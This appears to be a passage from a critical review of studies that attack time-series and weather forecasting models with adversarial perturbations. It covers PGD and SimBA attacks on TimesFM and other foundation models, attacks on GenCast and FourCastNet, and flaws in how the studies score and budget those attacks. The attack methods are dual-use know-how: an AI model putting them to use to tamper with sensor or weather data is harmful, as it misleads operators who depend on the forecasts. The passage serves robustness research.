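| Attacks on random sensors | 2.12 | 2.54–2.57 |
| Mixture of clean and attacked inputs | 2.31 | 2.75–2.78 |
| Attacks on sensors chosen by gradient | 2.09 | 2.45–2.47 |

The best version lost about 3% of its accuracy on clean data and cut the error under attack by 60%. The forecaster may have learned to rely less on any one sensor and to compare each with its neighbours. However, the test leaves out the study's strongest attack, which chose sensors by gradient and raised the ordinary forecaster's MAE to 6.47. The best version was trained on that attack, so testing it against the same attack would have been especially informative.

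A fair test also requires new attacks on the defended forecaster, because its weaknesses may differ from those of the undefended one. Galib and Bashyal's defence cut the GRU's error under FGSM from 0.28 to 0.06 on the electricity data, but they tested the defended model on inputs altered to fool the undefended one. An attacker with access to the defended model could compute new perturbations and might cause considerably more error.

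A forecaster that withstands every possible attack using the true future also withstands every attack without it, because knowing the future only adds to an attacker's options. But an audit tests only particular algorithms, which may miss the worst perturbation. On TimesNet, FGSM with labels raised the error by 86%, while an attack without labels could raise it by 105%. An operator should therefore run both kinds of attack on each past forecast and record the larger error.

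## How far small perturbations move forecasts

Whether an operator needs to worry about these attacks depends partly on how much an attacker has to change the input. Studies of large forecasters often call the perturbations minimal or imperceptible, but some look large when converted into degrees or kilowatts.

### Six foundation models under attack

A time series foundation model is a large forecaster pretrained on many datasets so that it can predict new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used eight datasets, including data on electricity use, solar power, weather, road traffic and sales, and gave the forecasters the last 128 values of each series.

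The untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from the clean forecast. A gradient-based attacker runs 300 steps of PGD. This works on only four of the models, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks the gradient.

The main query attack, SimBA, works on all six. It picks a direction from a fixed set, takes a small step that way and keeps the change if the loss rises. Otherwise, it tries the opposite step. SimBA did the most damage when the directions were wavelets, short patterns that change several neighbouring readings together. A second query attack, which estimates gradients by slightly changing one reading at a time, was the weakest. With 128 readings, its limit of 500 queries allows only about three complete gradient estimates.

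Zhang and colleagues score each attack by its relative error deviation,

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $E$ is the MAE divided by the average size of the actual values. A score of 1 means that the error doubled. The table gives the range of scores across the eight datasets.

| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
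| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not possible | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not possible | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was far more vulnerable than the other models. On electricity use, its clean error was 0.27 times the average load, and its score of 27 means that PGD raised the error by about seven times the average load. The forecasts moved by at least that much on average, because the average shift in a forecast is at least as large as the rise in its MAE. Knowing the true future would barely have helped this attacker, because it could have changed the attacked error by at most twice the clean error. However, an operator would probably notice a forecast several times the normal demand.

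The low PGD scores for TimeMoE don't show that it is robust. SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets, even though an attacker with gradients can do everything SimBA does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger, since both attacks had little effect on it in most tests. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks at once, but results from a single model aren't enough to establish that.

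### What the score compares

The study's written procedure appears to contradict its reported scores. For an untargeted attack, it uses the clean forecast as the reference series when computing RED. The clean error would then be the distance from the clean forecast to itself, which is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but every score would be huge or zero, and none could be negative.

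The published scores are moderate, and one is −0.01. Zhang and colleagues also describe the TimesFM results as errors up to 50 times the clean error, and they measure accuracy against the actual values elsewhere in the study. They must therefore have used the true future to compute the scores. The attack itself used only the clean forecast, so this involves no label leakage.

RED was introduced because attacks based on the clean forecast make it hard to compare models with different clean errors. But dividing by the clean error creates its own bias, which the RED paper acknowledges for models with very low clean error. On US births, SimBA raised the normalised error of both TimesFM and TimeMoE by about 0.06. TimesFM's RED was 3.16 and TimeMoE's only 1.60, because their clean errors were about 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. An operator who chose between them on RED would reject TimesFM, although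 it was the more accurate forecaster both before and after the attack.

### A budget that depends on the units

Zhang and colleagues cap the share of readings that the attacker may alter, at values from a quarter to all of them. They also cap the change to any reading at $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the input, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.25 and 1.

Variance is a poor scale for the perturbation budget because its units are squared. Suppose the temperatures in a window have a standard deviation of 5 °C. Their variance is 25, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$ allows a change of 6.25 °C and $\varepsilon = 1$ allows 25 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures have a standard deviation of 9 °F and a variance of 81, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$ allows a change of about 20 °F, or 11 °C. Changing the units nearly doubles the allowed change. For a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\varepsilon = 0.25$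 allows a change of only 0.0025.

This problem mostly disappears if the researchers first rescaled each series to a standard deviation of about 1. They don't say whether they did, though their fixed PGD step of 0.05 would suit such data. Even then, the budgets are not small. The scores average over 16 combinations of the two limits, and the typical combination lets the attacker alter about 60% of the readings by about 0.6 standard deviations each. Some of the study's illustrations use $\varepsilon$ up to 5.

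The comparison of attacks doesn't include random noise. Noise is unlikely to explain TimesFM errors of 15 to 50 times the clean error, because SimBA reached only five times the clean error with the same budgets. Noise might explain much of a score of 0.3.

### Flipped, scaled and drifting forecasts

The targeted attacks pull the forecast towards an altered copy of the clean forecast,

$$t_h = a\,f(x)_h + c_h,$$

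where $h$ is the forecast step. Setting $a = -1$ flips the forecast, $a = 0.5$ halves it and $a = 2$ doubles it. A drifting target keeps $a = 1$ and adds a fixed amount at each step, so that $c_h = 0.05h$ or $0.1h$. For these attacks, the score is the share of the distance to the target that the attack removes. Hitting the target exactly scores 1, and leaving the forecast alone scores 0.

| Forecaster, PGD | Flip | Halve | Double | Drift of 0.05 | Drift of 0.1 |
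|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Moirai | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| TimeMoE | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| UniTS | 0.45 | −0.76 | −0.01 | −0.17 | 0.09 |

TimesFM and Moirai were fairly easy to steer, and drift was the easiest target for both. SimBA also steered TimesFM, TimeMoE and TabPFN-TS a good part of the way to each of these targets, but had little success with Chronos.

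The negative scores are odd, because an attacker who leaves the input unchanged always scores 0. PGD can overshoot a nearby target if its steps are too large, and Zhang and colleagues report this at high budgets. Overshooting can't explain the negative scores for SimBA, which accepts only steps that bring the forecast closer to the target. When the target altered only the last quarter of the forecast, SimBA left UniTS's forecast about six times as far from the target as it started. Either the score measures a different distance from the one SimBA reduces, or some later step, such as clipping the perturbation to the budget, moved the forecast away from the target again.

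Targets that altered only part of the forecast generally produced much lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasters smooth over local changes, but the scoring method also penalises these attacks. Suppose the target raises the last quarter of a forecast by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average distance between forecast and target starts at 1. An attack that raises the whole forecast by 4 matches the target in the last quarter but overshoots it by 4 elsewhere. The average distance rises to 3, giving a score of −2.

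### Recent readings, longer inputs and larger models

For each forecast, Zhang and colleagues picked out the 25 readings with the largest gradients, which were mostly near the end of the input. This helps an attacker who tampers with a live sensor, because the recent readings they can change also tend to be the most influential.

Longer inputs made the clean forecasts more accurate but the attacks stronger. With half the readings altered, lengthening the input from 128 readings to 512 made the error under PGD more than seven times as large. But the attacker also altered four times as many readings, 256 instead of 64. In a linear forecaster with weights of a similar size, that alone would move the forecast four times as far. A test that kept the number of altered readings fixed would show whether longer inputs are themselves a weakness.

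Larger models were usually more vulnerable to PGD, but size had no consistent effect under SimBA. TimesFM was an exception, as the 500-million-parameter version scored better than the 200-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poor clean accuracy, which lowers its relative score. The same effect may explain why short-term forecasts usually looked more vulnerable than long-term ones.

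Developers have since released newer versions of some of these forecasters, so the extreme scores for the earlier TimesFM may not apply to TimesFM-2.5. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) studies how Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 handle different time series patterns but does not appear to attack them. It also notes that the published benchmark results for Chronos-2 are only aggregate scores, which makes it hard to trace a weakness to a particular kind of series.

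### Attacks on weather models

AI weather models provide the most convincing example of a small perturbation with a large effect. They also provide a good example of a perturbation that sounds small but is large. The models take in the state of the whole atmosphere at once, so an attacker can spread a perturbation over millions of values.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a Google model that starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast over 40 steps. The model's input is two successive states of the atmosphere, each with more than five million values at 65,160 grid points. The attacker picks a place and a quantity, such as the wind speed over London, and pushes its forecast for two days later as high as possible. The attack needs neither the true future nor a target series. Computing gradients through all 40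 steps would take too much memory and time, so the attack approximates them using two steps.

The tests covered 100 cities at random times in 2022. With the highest limit on perturbation size, the attack raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C on average, the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second and rainfall by 221 mm in 12 hours. In other tests, it removed a cyclone's rain from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

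Imgrund and colleagues measure the budget against the background error, the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the state that meteorologists later estimate from observations. They cap the "increase in noise" at 0.25% of this error's standard deviation, which could mean two things. The perturbation's own standard deviation might be 0.25% of the background error's. Alternatively, the perturbation might raise the total noise by 0.25%, in which case its standard deviation is about 7% of the background error's, because independent errors add as squares:

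$$\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.07.$$

Their detection results fit the second meaning better. They tested whether a defender who knew the normal variance exactly could notice the extra noise. With five million values, chance alone changes the measured variance by about 0.06%. Under the first meaning, the attack would add less than 0.001% to the variance, so the test would flag every version of the attack at the same false-alarm rate. Instead, it flagged 0.2% of attacks on rainfall and 3% of attacks on wind.

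The perturbation is small under either meaning. If the background error in temperature were 1 °C, the perturbation's standard deviation would be 0.0025 °C or 0.07 °C, yet it shifts the forecast by 24.6 °C. There is no random-noise baseline, but ordinary weather data already contain much larger errors that don't routinely change forecasts by 25 °C, so the effect must come from the perturbation's pattern and not its size. A shift this large would also be much larger than the error of a normal two-day forecast, so the attacker would gain little from knowing the true weather.

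The budget limits the standard deviation over the whole globe rather than the change at each point, so an attacker who concentrated the perturbation in 1% of the grid could make it ten times as large there. Checking the data near the target might therefore catch more attacks than the global test did.

The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. That percentage refers to the amount of noise, so the attack may still alter values all over the grid. It also alters the combined estimate of the atmosphere, not the satellite readings that go into it. A real attacker would have to get the perturbation through the process that merges those readings with other data, and maintain it as new forecasts replaced old ones.

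The attacker also needs the model's weights, which are public for many leading weather models. Querying an operational model instead would be slow. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries to a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

### A temperature change of 16 degrees

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, another neural weather model, with perturbations they called imperceptible. Their attack makes the one-day forecast resemble the five-day forecast. It can alter only the temperature near the ground, or only the temperature in a rectangle over South America, with penalties for extreme values and abrupt changes.

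They compare the perturbation's size with random noise that FourCastNet is known to withstand. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on standardised data, and it affects all 20 weather variables at every grid point. The temperature attack had an overall Euclidean length 0.565 times that of the noise. But the attack packs this length into one variable out of 20, so the typical change to each temperature is

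$$0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.76$$

standard deviations, about two and a half times the noise.

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), which studies a similar attack, helps convert this into degrees. It gives a standard deviation of 21 °C for near-surface temperature in ERA5, the global weather record that both studies use. If Arif and colleagues scaled their data in the same way, the typical change was about 16 °C. The South American attack had only 0.105 times the length of the noise, but the rectangle covers only about 6% of the grid. If the attack altered only temperature there, the typical change was about 12 °C.

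A meteorologist would notice such changes. The global standard deviation is large because it includes the temperature difference between the poles and the tropics, which has little to do with how uncertain the temperature is in any one place. Even a tenth of it, 2.1 °C, is more than the average error of 1.8 °C that Deng and colleagues report for their version of FourCastNet.

The results are also modest for such large changes. An attacker who can change temperatures by up to 16 degrees could probably have written the later temperatures directly into the input. Over South America, the attacked forecast changed but did not resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that this is because the model mixes in air from outside the rectangle.

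Deng and colleagues included a fairly demanding noise baseline, which generates several random perturbations and keeps the one whose forecast comes closest to the target. In tests on North American rainfall, optimised attacks generally came much closer to the target. In one example near New York, the best random perturbation changed the forecast at the target about as accurately as the optimised attacks, but it also disturbed the forecast everywhere else, which made it easier to detect. The optimised attacks had this problem to a lesser degree. Larger budgets brought their forecasts closer to the target but also caused more errors outside it.

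That example allowed changes of up to 2.5, with no unit given. If the unit is kilograms per square metre, the limit is more than twice the 99th percentile of the rainfall records. If it is standard deviations, 2.5 is also large.

### Faults that nobody optimised

Sensors also fail without an attacker, and these failures can be far larger than an adversarial perturbation. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on four kinds of simulated fault. The first is a brief spike that also appears at the wrong time. The second breaks the relationship between series that normally move together. In the third, the series changes to a new trend and rhythm, and readings around the change go missing. The fourth starts with one faulty sensor and spreads to the series that depend on it.

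The fault goes in the part of the input that a scoring rule rates as most important to the forecast. The rule works partly by hiding each part in turn and measuring how far a reference forecaster's output moves. No optimiser searches for the most damaging values. The forecasters then read 336 values, including the fault, and predict the next 96, whose true values the fault doesn't change.

The first two kinds of fault did little harm, with a median rise in squared error of at most 18% for every forecaster. The other two typically multiplied the error by ten or more, and often by hundreds. The table averages over all four kinds.

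| Forecaster | Clean MSE | MSE with faults | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| FEDformer (transformer) | 1.07 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| N-BEATS (lightweight network) | 0.45 | 21.6 | 54.6 |
| Last value repeated | 1.24 | 129.5 | 106 |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 555 |

Repeating the last value shows how large the faults are, because this forecast moves exactly as far as the last reading does. Its MSE rose by 128, so the faults must have moved that reading by about 11 standard deviations (the square root of 128), assuming the data are standardised, as the clean errors suggest. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not make a change that large.

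Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are the most accurate forecasters on clean data and the most fragile under faults. By their ratio, TimesFM was more than five times as fragile as repeating the last value. But its RMSE with faults was only about 12% higher, and most of the difference in the ratio comes from its lower clean error. Similarly, faults added slightly less to the MSE of N-BEATS than to that of FEDformer, but the ratio for N-BEATS was more than twice as high. Zhao and colleagues point out this problem and also report the absolute increases in error, which were largest for the three foundation models.

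The faults hardly changed the LSTM's forecasts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way a recurrent network smooths its input over time. The effect of a reading 11 standard deviations from normal may also have been limited because an LSTM passes its inputs through functions that level off at extreme values. This wouldn't protect against a small perturbation, which stays in the range where the network responds normally. An operator therefore can't use a forecaster's ranking on large faults to predict how well it would withstand an attack, or the reverse.

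### Percentages and the figures behind them

Even when two studies measure the same error, their percentages may not be comparable, because they may divide the increase by different baselines. In the 2022 traffic study by Liu and colleagues, MAE rose from 1.975 to 6.133 under attack. This is a 211% increase over the clean error, but the study reports 67.8% because it divides the increase by the attacked error. If $R$ is the increase as a fraction of the clean error, the reported figure is $R/(1+R)$, which is always below 100%.

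| Attacked error, as a multiple of clean | Rise relative to clean error | Rise as a share of attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 211% | 68% |
| 10 | 900% | 90% |
| 50 | 4,900% | 98% |

The second kind of percentage makes strong attacks look alike. The worst PGD attack on TimesFM multiplied the error by 50 and the mildest by 16, but by this measure they would score 98% and 94%.

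If a study reports both the clean and attacked errors, readers can calculate either percentage. Readers also need the budget in the units of the data. In the traffic study, the attacker could change speeds by up to half their full range at a tenth of the sensors. An operator can learn far more from that description than from "$\varepsilon = 0.5$". A study that tests several budgets should report results for each one, because an average can hide that only the largest did any harm.

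Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much of the damage comes from choosing the perturbation well. The noise should change the same readings as the attack, by the same amounts, but with random signs. Arif and colleagues instead compare the overall lengths of the perturbations, which can make a concentrated attack look smaller than noise even when it changes each reading it alters by more.

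| | Budget | Forecast shift | Clean and attacked error | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Multiple of variance | No | Clean error and ratio | No |
| Imgrund and colleagues | Relative to background error | Yes | No | No |
| Arif and colleagues | Length relative to noise | Maps only | Maps only | From earlier work |
| Liu and colleagues, traffic | Share of speed range | Yes | Yes | No |

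Readers can't always work out the forecast shift from the errors. The average shift must lie between the difference of the clean and attacked MAE and their sum. For TimesFM on electricity use, this range is narrow, from about 7.4 to 7.9 times the average load. For UniTS on the same data, PGD raised the error only from 0.28 to about 0.33, so the average shift could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61. The shift can be much larger than the change in error because a forecast can move past the true value and end up about as far away on the other side.
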